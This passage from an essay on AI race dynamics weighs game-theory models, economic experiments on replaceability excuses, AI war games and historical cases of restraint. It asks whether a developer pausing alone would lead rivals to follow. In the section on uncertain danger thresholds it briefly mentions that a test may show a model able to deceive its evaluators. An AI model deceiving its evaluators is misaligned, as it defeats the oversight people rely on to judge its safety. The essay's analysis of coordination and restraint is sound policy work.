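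Katzke and Futerman concluded that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, states that both hold back get a payoff of 10 each, and states that both race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these figures, a state should hold back if its rival is more than 11% likely to do so, and even inspections that are far from perfect could give enough assurance.

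That result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. A government that believes it can control the system and avoid a war will value winning at much more than 2, and if it values winning at more than 10, it faces a prisoner's dilemma again. The argument is strongest against people who say both that superintelligence would give its owner total dominance and that building it would be fairly safe. It also fits states better than companies, because a state might bomb a rival's data centres and a company wouldn't.

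Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI is an ordinary technology, countries have little reason to race for it. No country gained a lasting lead in electricity, cars or computers, and every developed country now has all three. A country two years behind in AI would normally have slightly worse AI, just as a country without the latest stealth bomber has slightly worse planes. The exception would be AI that improved itself so fast that the leader pulled away almost overnight, but then the developer would have no time to correct its mistakes at each stage. Alexander objected to people who dismiss the dangers by saying AI is just another technology, then refuse to slow down because they say the race is too important to lose.

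*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these considerations in one model. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing carries no risk. The model expresses the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

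Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Under the formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each should pause whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that might not win by racing has less reason to take the risk.

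The model also has a region called "Subversion", where the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning with both sides racing, this happens when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of a safe win. The leader does better by pausing even though it knows its rival will take advantage. However, a "pause" in this model is quite mild, since the leader keeps a 62% chance of winning. A developer that stopped training altogether for several years could not count on such good odds.

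### The case that it is neither game

Some people reject both games because they expect the winner to take everything. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a tweet by Hunter Ash that contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and it refrains because its enemy would fire back. In Ash's view, building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and a country that held back would have lost before it could retaliate.

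Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gave this argument its strongest mathematical form. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and D the cost of a disaster to each side. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines and cancels out. Deploying first is therefore better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be. For example, if I is 1, π is 50% and D is 20, a developer does better by deploying first once V exceeds 2. With the risk of disaster included, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds 22. Tan called the range between these values the "suicide region", and a larger D makes it wider. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast,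 a side that waits survives, so D does not cancel and a worse war is a stronger deterrent.

Tan reached this result by assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer waits. He defended the assumption on the ground that the race is already under way, but whether rivals would continue is the very point in dispute. Let w be the chance that nobody deploys if the developer waits. Deploying first is then better only if

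πV − I > w(1 − π)D.

The size of the disaster matters again. With the same figures, the threshold value for deploying rises from 2 to 4 if w is 10%, and to 12 if w is 50%. For a disaster as large as human extinction, even a very small w could justify waiting. Tan's cancellation is therefore correct if replacement is certain, but weakens quickly once there is any doubt about replacement.

In Tan's analysis, a developer that believes it is safer than its rival has an additional reason to deploy first. Tan called this the "saviour premium" and calculated it as D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If the developer gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 70%, and D is 20, the premium is 2. Greater danger therefore makes the developer hurry more. Both developers can believe they are the safer one, though they cannot both be right. Katja Grace, in TIME's *AI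 Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), compared such a developer to someone in a crowd on thin ice who sprints for riches on the far shore, confident of sprinting more carefully than someone else would.

Other models lead to the pessimistic conclusion because their payoffs leave out catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone must become less secure by this measure, because the formula doesn't include the benefit of avoiding a disaster. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a more distant one. Some governments may well think this way, but that isn't evidence that they are right.

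*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* replies that fear of losing cannot by itself make a developer break a mutual pause. If the rival has paused, the developer in the stag hunt above gets 6 for pausing and 4 for racing, whatever the loser's payoff is. The loser's payoff does affect how sure the developer must be that its rival will pause. Suppose losing the race were as bad as a catastrophe, so that a lone pauser got −20 instead of 2 when no catastrophe occurred. The game would still be a stag hunt, but the developer would need to be about 90% sure, instead of 37%.

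Few developers could be 90% sure that a rival that had promised nothing would also pause, so the winner-takes-all objection is much stronger against a lone pause than against an agreement with inspections.

### Repeated rounds and a finish line

Developers make these choices again with every new model. Repetition can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish the other later. Suppose for simplicity that the developers play the game in the top row of the table again and again, with the same payoffs each time. Both promise to pause until one of them continues, and after that to continue forever. A developer that cheats gains 2.5 in that round and loses 3.5 in every later round. On average, it gains nothing by cheating if there is always at least a 42% chance of another round.

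However, AGI might end the game. Abraham and colleagues modelled this by giving AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 1%, the countries can expect 99 more rounds of ordinary profits before it arrives, so they have a lot to lose if cooperation breaks down. If it is 50%, they can expect only one. The threat of future punishment therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, found that risks that build up along the way could instead create conditions for cooperation.

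*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online essay, argues that the race's finish line rules out cooperation. At some level of capability, the leader would improve so fast that nobody could catch up, leaving no later round in which to punish it. Inspectors might also miss dangerous research, which can look harmless until it succeeds. For decisions under deep uncertainty, the essay uses the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. It argues that this rule favors cheating, because a country that paused might regret being dominated forever, while one that cheated might regret only the sanctions or military strikes it faced if caught.

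A commenter replied that a cheat may build something it cannot control and lose along with everyone else. Including that outcome changes the essay's calculation. With the payoffs in the table's example, the worst regret from pausing is 4, for missing the chance to win alone, and the worst from continuing is 26, for causing a catastrophe when both could have paused. If being dominated were as bad as catastrophe, the regrets would be 25 and 26, too close for the rule to give much guidance. The commenter also thought inspectors could watch for advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which are hard to hide. The essay's author answered that better methods might let someone reach the critical level with less hardware, which is a fair worry about any limit that lasts for many years.

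The game can also change over time as dangers accumulate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A company that considers only the next round sees no dilemma, because two unsafe companies earn 2 each and two safe ones only 1. But each unsafe choice adds to a company's own risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole race, two companies that are always safe earn 59 each on average, while two that are always unsafe each earn 68 times their chance of survival. The unsafe pair does worse if the final risk is above about 13%.

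Repeated play also lets one developer move first. If a developer in the stag hunt stops publicly and its rival can check that it has stopped, the rival gets 6 for pausing too and 4 for continuing, so it should pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would continue and get 8.5. A lone pause can therefore start a joint one if the rival is worried enough about the danger. If it isn't, the first mover may at least find that out before losing much of its lead.

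### More than two developers

A stag hunt becomes harder as the number of hunters grows. Suppose a developer in the middle row faces four rivals instead of one, and a single holdout would ruin the pause. The chance that all four pause must still be above 37%. If they decide independently, each must be about 78% likely to pause. Roussel and colleagues likewise expected that a pause would be stable under fewer conditions if they added states to their model.

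But real developers don't decide independently. One company's pause may make the next more likely, and a national law would in effect reduce the number of players. The assumption that one holdout ruins everything is also too strong if the holdout is years behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the safe-or-unsafe race to larger groups in a different way. All the companies share each round's benefit, but only those that choose safety give anything up to produce it, so every company is tempted to leave safety to the others.

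### What the models cannot show

Models of this kind must be given values for p1, p2 and how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing, and small changes in these values can reverse the advice. Abraham and colleagues also assumed that both countries see the same risks and that haste always improves a country's chances of finishing first. They noted that an accident caused by haste might instead provoke a public backlash and slow the hasty country down.

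The models also treat a company or a state as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues pointed out that a government facing an election may prefer a quick success to a policy that serves the country better over ten years. Most of the models also allow only two choices, so they cannot represent a developer that slows down by a third.

Even a correct model shows only what would serve the players. Grace observed in TIME that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors at those companies care a great deal. Tan found that the players deploy earlier than would be best for both of them together, because each counts only its own share of the damage. In a real catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be people outside the game. So even if a company proved that continuing was its best strategy, that would not give the public a reason to let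 it continue.

The choice of game-theory model may influence the race itself. Askell and colleagues analysed companies as if they cared only about profit, though they did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma can be self-fulfilling too. If the race is a stag hunt, each developer's decision depends on what it expects the others to do, so executives who keep telling one another that nobody can risk stopping are making it less likely that anyone will.

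## Experiments and war games: how people act when others might

Many of the games in the last section depend on what each side expects the other to do. Economists have tested how such expectations affect behaviour, mostly by offering students small sums of money, and since 2020 people have played a war game in which they race to build advanced AI. These experiments and war games don't directly test a company's decision to pause, but they show how people use the replacement claim and when they will follow someone who holds back.

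### Harm that someone else would do anyway

In "Morals and Markets" (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a mouse die, in a design described in Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% accepted the death for €10 or less. Another 72 people took part in pairs. The seller had charge of a mouse and could bargain with the buyer over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died. In these pairs, 72% of sellers gave up the mouse, and in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did. According to *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the study, 27% of those who decided alone refused even €50.

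This is weaker evidence for the "someone else will" excuse than it looks. Most of the increase occurred when a seller faced a single buyer and could not use the excuse, because they knew the mouse would live if they refused. In the larger market, a seller who refused could be replaced, because two sellers had to go without a buyer, but this added only four percentage points. Other researchers found that the gap between markets and lone decisions disappeared when both groups made their choices repeatedly.

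Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. A person is pivotal if the outcome depends on their choice. In one treatment, people decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. In the other, groups of eight decided at the same time about eight mice. Anyone who took the money received €10, but if even one person took it, all eight mice died. A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with donations of €15 per person to a charity for children with cancer. It also added a treatment in which the eight chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. The table gives the share who took the money.

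| Experiment | Alone | Eight at once | Eight in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 46% | 59% | – |
| Donation, first round | 40% | 58% | 72% |
| Donation, second round | about 40% | 71% | 86% |

The share of people who did harm was 13 to 46 percentage points higher when others could do it instead. The effect on outcomes was larger. Every group of eight whose members decided simultaneously killed its mice or destroyed its donation, as did 28 of the 30 groups whose members decided in turn.

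The mouse figures probably understate the excuse's effect, because a group member whose choice decided the outcome would kill eight mice instead of one. Falk and colleagues estimated that only 9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if they decided alone.

They explained the results with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the other seven all refuse, and let c be how much a person minds the deaths, as a multiple of how much they want the €10. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

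c ≤ 1/p.

A person who is certain to be pivotal takes the money only if they want it at least as much as they mind the deaths. If their chance of being pivotal is 10%, they take it unless they mind the deaths more than ten times as much as they want the money. Each person who takes the money lowers that chance for the rest, which tempts people with stronger scruples to take it too.

Under this rule, an AI developer has much less excuse to go ahead than a student with a mouse. Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the profit from its next model would be good. It should stop if there is more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that stopping would prevent a catastrophe, provided stopping does not raise the risk in some other way.

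Subjects underestimated how replaceable they were. Given how people chose, the chance that seven others would all donate was about 0.2%, but subjects rated it far higher. Uninvolved observers made much the same mistake, even though the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses. About 18% of the subjects who were sure they could not save the mice still refused the money, presumably because they thought it wrong to take it.

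Disappointment made people less willing to refuse the money. When groups chose in turn, 43% of those who went first took the money in the first round, about the same as among people deciding alone. Seventeen of the 30 refused, but only two of their groups went on to save the donation. In the second round, 77% of first movers took the money. A developer that pauses and finds that nobody follows may likewise be harder to persuade the next time. Among later movers, about a third took the money while the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once someone had destroyed it.

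### Whether a shared norm helps

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people still use the excuse when they agree that an act is wrong. In their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that subjects did not use it if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, subjects were more likely to act selfishly when someone else could do so in their place. In the published version, which has the same title (2023), they wrote only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect.

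*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) describes an experiment in which most people broke a norm against harmful trades when others could make those trades instead. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Each person could trade one unit in the first market, three in the second, and up to 15 in the third. Fifteen units was the whole market, so holding back in the third market saved no donations if the others kept trading. The least profitable trades left the buyer and seller 20 cents to share. In the third market, 83% of people tried to make trades that brought tiny gains and did comparatively large harm, compared with 16% and 32% in the first two. Yet people rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets.

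To check whether a few unscrupulous traders could have produced this result by taking over the market, Ziegler and colleagues formed groups of people whose earlier choices showed moderate scruples, and told them so. These groups traded just as much. The experimenters also showed some traders figures from a busy earlier session and others figures from a quiet one, and those who saw the busy session traded more. So beliefs about what others will do can cause harmful behaviour as well as excuse it afterwards. Even careful AI companies may therefore behave like the rest once they are convinced that the rest will go ahead.

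The two studies are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that agreeing something is wrong may not stop people from doing it when breaking the norm carries no penalty. A frontier developer acts in public and has more to lose than an anonymous trader, as long as its staff, customers and rivals agree on what it should have done.

Merely hearing the excuse has a much smaller effect. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,414 people chosen to represent the German population. One question offered a flight from Munich to Paris or a train that cost €25 more and caused far lower emissions. Some participants also read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In a preliminary analysis, this group chose the flight 5.5 percentage points more often than people who had read nothing extra. The effect was similar for a cheap T-shirt and not significant for imported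 apples. Reading that the seat might stay empty had a larger effect, raising the share who chose the flight by 12 points. An AI company that has already trained a model, or bought the chips for the next one, can argue both that someone else might go ahead and that its model or chips might go unused.

The final analysis, in Holzmann's *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), weakened the finding about replacement. The replacement excuse had no clear effect beyond that of neutral information about the choice. People overestimated the share of others who chose the selfish option by 11 to 23 points, but correcting them did not change their choices. Ziegler and colleagues' traders did respond to information about others, perhaps because they could actually replace one another, whereas Holzmann's consumers only read that someone might replace them.

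In another of Holzmann's experiments, some buyers shared a market with a second consumer who could buy whatever they left. Support for a carbon price was five points lower among these replaceable buyers than among other buyers if the revenue went to the general state budget, and no different under the two other uses of the revenue that Holzmann tested. Replaceable buyers were therefore no more supportive of a rule that binds everyone, whereas AI companies that call a lone pause pointless often say they would accept such rules.

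### Following a leader, and what it costs to lead

The donation experiment was harsh for first movers because one selfish person could undo everyone else's restraint. In a public-goods game, partial cooperation still does some good. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) gave 44 students 20 tokens each and put them in groups of four. A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each token contributed therefore left its owner 0.6 tokens worse off but paid the group 1.6 tokens in total.

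The students filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average amount the other three might give. This separates their willingness to cooperate from their guesses about what others would do. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, though usually somewhat less than the others gave. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% gave more as the others' average rose to about half the tokens, then gave less as it rose further.

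With these payoffs, it is easy to work out what leading costs. Suppose a leader contributes all 20 tokens and the three followers contribute a fraction m of that on average. The leader ends up with

0.4 × (20 + 60m) = 8 + 24m.

If nobody had contributed, the leader would have kept 20. The leader does at least as well by contributing if followers match, on average, at least half of the leader's contribution. If half the followers match fully and the rest give nothing, the leader just breaks even. If the matchers give only 80% as much as the leader, m is 40% and the leader ends up with 17.6, a loss of 12%. The leader's loss is small in this example, but a follower who gives nothing gets 37.6, far more than the 20 they would have kept if nobody had contributed.

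The students in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment responded to an average contribution, not to one person who had visibly gone first. Werner Güth, Vittoria Levati, Matthias Sutter and Eline van der Heijden (2007) tested the effect of having a leader in *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*. In groups with a leader, one member contributed first, and the others saw the amount before choosing their own. These groups contributed more than groups without a leader, and the increase was larger when the leader could also exclude a member. Followers tended to give less than the leader, so leaders earned less than followers. When groups could decide whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to appoint one, although groups with leaders did much better.

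An AI developer that pauses first can set an example, but it can't exclude a rival from the market. Governments, or the firms that supply chips and data centres, might be able to. Whether it is worth setting an example alone depends on how much it would help if only some rivals followed. If two of four rivals slowed down and this gave safety researchers more time, the public-goods game would be the better guide. If one remaining racer could cause the whole catastrophe, the donation experiment would be the closer match. In that experiment, 15 of the 17 first movers who refused the money in the first round achieved nothing by refusing.

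### Why an unclear danger line undermines cooperation

Cooperation also depends on how precisely people know where the danger begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this with German students in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Each member of a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips to prevent a catastrophe. Half the chips cost 10 cents each and half cost €1, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each player. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge contributions, but neither was binding.

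When the groups knew they needed 150 chips, most avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, groups contributed far too little and catastrophe was almost certain.

The payoffs explain why. If a group is about to reach a known threshold of exactly 150, a player who withholds a €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have paid back 5 cents, but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributing the chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player, or 20 cents with the payback. A selfish player therefore keeps the chip, even though contributing it would be worth €2 to the ten players together and they would all be better off if everyone contributed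 everything.

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range. With the payoffs above, a selfish player has reason to contribute the last €1 chip only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Behaviour changed sharply with the width. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide.

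Most AI warning signs leave wide uncertainty about where the danger begins. A test may show that a model can deceive its evaluators without showing how much more capable a model would have to be to cause a disaster. Each developer can then reason, perhaps correctly, that its own next model will probably not cross that threshold, even though the developers together run a large risk. These experiments suggest that persuading companies that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought would do little to help them cooperate. Better measurements of where the danger begins could help much more.

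Developers could instead agree on a line of their own, such as a score on a particular test. But that agreement would need its own penalty, because a developer that exceeded the score might suffer no harm, whereas in the experiment the catastrophe was the penalty for falling short. AI may also be harder because the chips in the experiment were added together, so a generous player could make up for a mean one, but nobody can make up for a developer that builds a catastrophic system. On the other hand, there are fewer frontier developers than players in these groups, and they have longer to talk.

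### What players do in an AI race

War games are much less controlled than these experiments, but the players face choices closer to those of real developers and governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually played two states and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn, a team divided its research effort between lines of AI development and chose up to two policy actions, which could be almost anything. Teams committed to their moves before seeing the others' and could keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. Each team had its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everyone lost.

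Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and four were for groups from AI companies. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. Many players therefore knew the dangers of a race, but they generally raced anyway. Teams playing companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own work.

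Teams sometimes reached agreements, but the study is better evidence of how they did so than of how often, because its findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. In their experience, cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it. Even then, trust was difficult and deception was common. Yet good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

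Several things changed the course of a game:

- Theft. Teams stole AI models or the methods behind them in nearly every game, and rival teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time.
- Force. The teams tended to divide into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
- Shortages. Disruptions to the supply of chips, often after a conflict over Taiwan, slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.
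- Assurances. Agreements that protected each state's independence and values were often necessary for a good outcome.

The first of these supports the replacement claim, since a developer's lead matters little if rivals can steal its work. The second weakens the argument that a country has to race to be safe, because getting close to victory was itself dangerous. The facilitators said running the games had made them much more worried about a direct military conflict and more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western states.

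A newer experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), found that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. The section on game theory describes the players' payoffs. If real companies behave the same way, a pause by the leader might make the laggards feel less desperate, whereas a pause by a laggard would leave the leader free to carry on.

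### From students and role players to companies

The experimenters designed the mouse and donation experiments so that subjects were replaceable, and subjects knew that one selfish choice was enough to cause the harm. AI developers disagree about whether they are replaceable, so these studies show what people do when they believe they are, but not whether a particular developer is right to believe it.

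Stakes of €10 are a less serious problem than they seem, at least for people who weigh consequences. By Falk and colleagues' rule, what matters is the harm relative to the gain, and AI raises both enormously. The percentages cannot be applied to companies, but there is no obvious reason to expect the excuse to lose its appeal when billions are at stake. Executives and politicians have used it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by arguing that less scrupulous Western countries would quickly take Britain's place.

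Companies differ from students in ways that could make them more or less restrained. The Bonn experimenters paid their subjects in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what they had chosen, whereas a frontier developer's decision about whether to pause will be in the news. That publicity could shame the developer into restraint, or expose it to pressure from investors who want it to go faster. A company's decisions also involve many people, and each of them can argue that a colleague or a rival firm would do the work anyway. The experiments probably apply more closely to an engineer deciding whether to work on the next model than to the company as a whole.

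Role play has the opposite weakness. The decisions in Intelligence Rising look like real ones, but the players lose nothing if the game ends in catastrophe. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the study, and they acknowledged that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. The rules shape the results too, because teams that are allowed to steal models will do so. The games are useful for finding moves that a developer or government ought to prepare for, such as an attack on the leader's data centres, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a real rival is to stop when a competitor does.

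## Restraint in other technologies: four historical cases

Scientists and governments have held back dangerous technologies before, and historians now know a good deal about what their rivals did next. None of the four cases below involves a company pausing work on its main product, and the physicists of 1939 wanted only to withhold their results while continuing their research. But the rivals were real and had a lot at stake, unlike students and role players.

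### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared since the early 1930s that one atomic reaction might trigger others in a chain, and that someone could use this to make a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and disliked secrecy. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible after all.

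Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. On 2 February Szilard warned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was working on the same question, that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they decided to. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the idea with "Nuts!", and Joliot-Curie received no cable for weeks. In mid-March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard's group had just found the same thing, and after a long argument they asked their journal to hold back the results.

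A friend of Szilard's finally cabled Paris with a full proposal at the end of March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Prominent British physicists backed the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot-Curie refused. His group strongly doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, and feared that whoever published first would get the credit and then the funding for nuclear power. The group had probably also seen a news report that wrongly credited its discovery to the Washington group. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, attributed the refusal to the publication of a single letter.

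The French relied on a version of the replacement claim, thinking that physicists everywhere were hard at work on the question. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it had already agreed to wait. Others would surely have tried the experiment eventually, but it needed unusual skill and equipment, and with war approaching even a short delay could have mattered. On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research, and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

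When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the neutral United States, the government let physicists decide what to publish. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few colleagues to hold back papers too. In June 1940, after two Berkeley physicists published a step towards making plutonium, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send all fission papers to his committee first. Within weeks, nearly a year and a half after Szilard's letter, the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission.

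This secrecy may have hindered the German programme. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon would work, and Fermi reluctantly kept the measurement secret. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart wrote only that publication might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. This caution seems right, because American secrecy only left the Germans' own mistake uncorrected, and a working reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb.

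*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, which disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace judged that Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord emphasised that Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project, and concluded that rival AI teams would likewise stay close behind a secretive leader. American physicists withheld their results from Germany while building the bomb, so the episode provides evidence about slowing a rival but little about what happens when the leader stops work.

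### Nuclear tests, 1958–1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Radioactive fallout alarmed people around the world after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to trace the negotiations that followed.

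On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets gave up little by halting, because they had finished their largest series of tests only days before. The American and British governments dismissed the offer as propaganda, and four weeks later the United States began a series of 35 explosions in the Pacific. At this stage, the prediction that rivals would carry on regardless was correct.

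But the Soviet announcement put heavy political pressure on the American government. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister agreed to a conference of experts on how to detect tests, which met in Geneva that summer. The day after it finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. All three countries rushed through more tests in September and October, so the Soviet Union's lone halt lasted about six months. The joint moratorium began in November.

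The Soviet halt was only part of the cause. Eisenhower had considered a moratorium as early as 1954, complaining that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His science advisers had also been developing arguments for limits. The halt probably sped up a decision the president already half wanted to make, against the advice of his military and his Atomic Energy Commission.

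The moratorium lasted nearly three years without an agreed system of inspection. The Geneva experts had estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect even small explosions in the atmosphere and 90% of underground tests above five kilotons. The remaining underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then eight to ten, and Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets feared that inspectors would discover how far they had exaggerated their stock of deliverable weapons, an exaggeration that also fed American fears of a "missile gap".

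Khrushchev, under pressure from his military, resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy resumed underground tests within about two weeks but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Breaking the moratorium gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months in atmospheric testing, but the United States could respond before it became decisive.

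In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers went on developing weapons through underground tests. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years. Partial cooperation still helped, as in the public-goods game, because the harm from fallout depends on how many bombs countries explode.

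### Biological weapons, 1969–1992

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, whatever other countries did. The danger was known partly from secret American trials, which had shown that such weapons could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The review finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer enemies would acquire germ weapons as a cheap substitute for nuclear ones, and so wanted to suggest that germ weapons were not worth having. Criticism of the Vietnam War probably influenced the decision too. The United States kept its nuclear weapons and could expect to gain from stopping even if the Soviet Union continued its own biological programme.

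Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then agreed on a text with the United States that left out the British draft's on-site inspections and its ban on research. All three countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive secret expansion of its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest that any country has run. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that it comprised 40 to 50 facilities, including factories that could have begun producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. In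 October 1989, twenty years after Nixon's announcement, a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain and described the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, and Boris Yeltsin admitted it only in 1992. When Leitenberg testified, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

Of the four cases, this one most supports the claim that rivals will continue. A treaty and two decades of American restraint did not stop the Soviet programme. It had begun in 1928, when no other country had one, so it was never simply a reaction to what rivals were doing.

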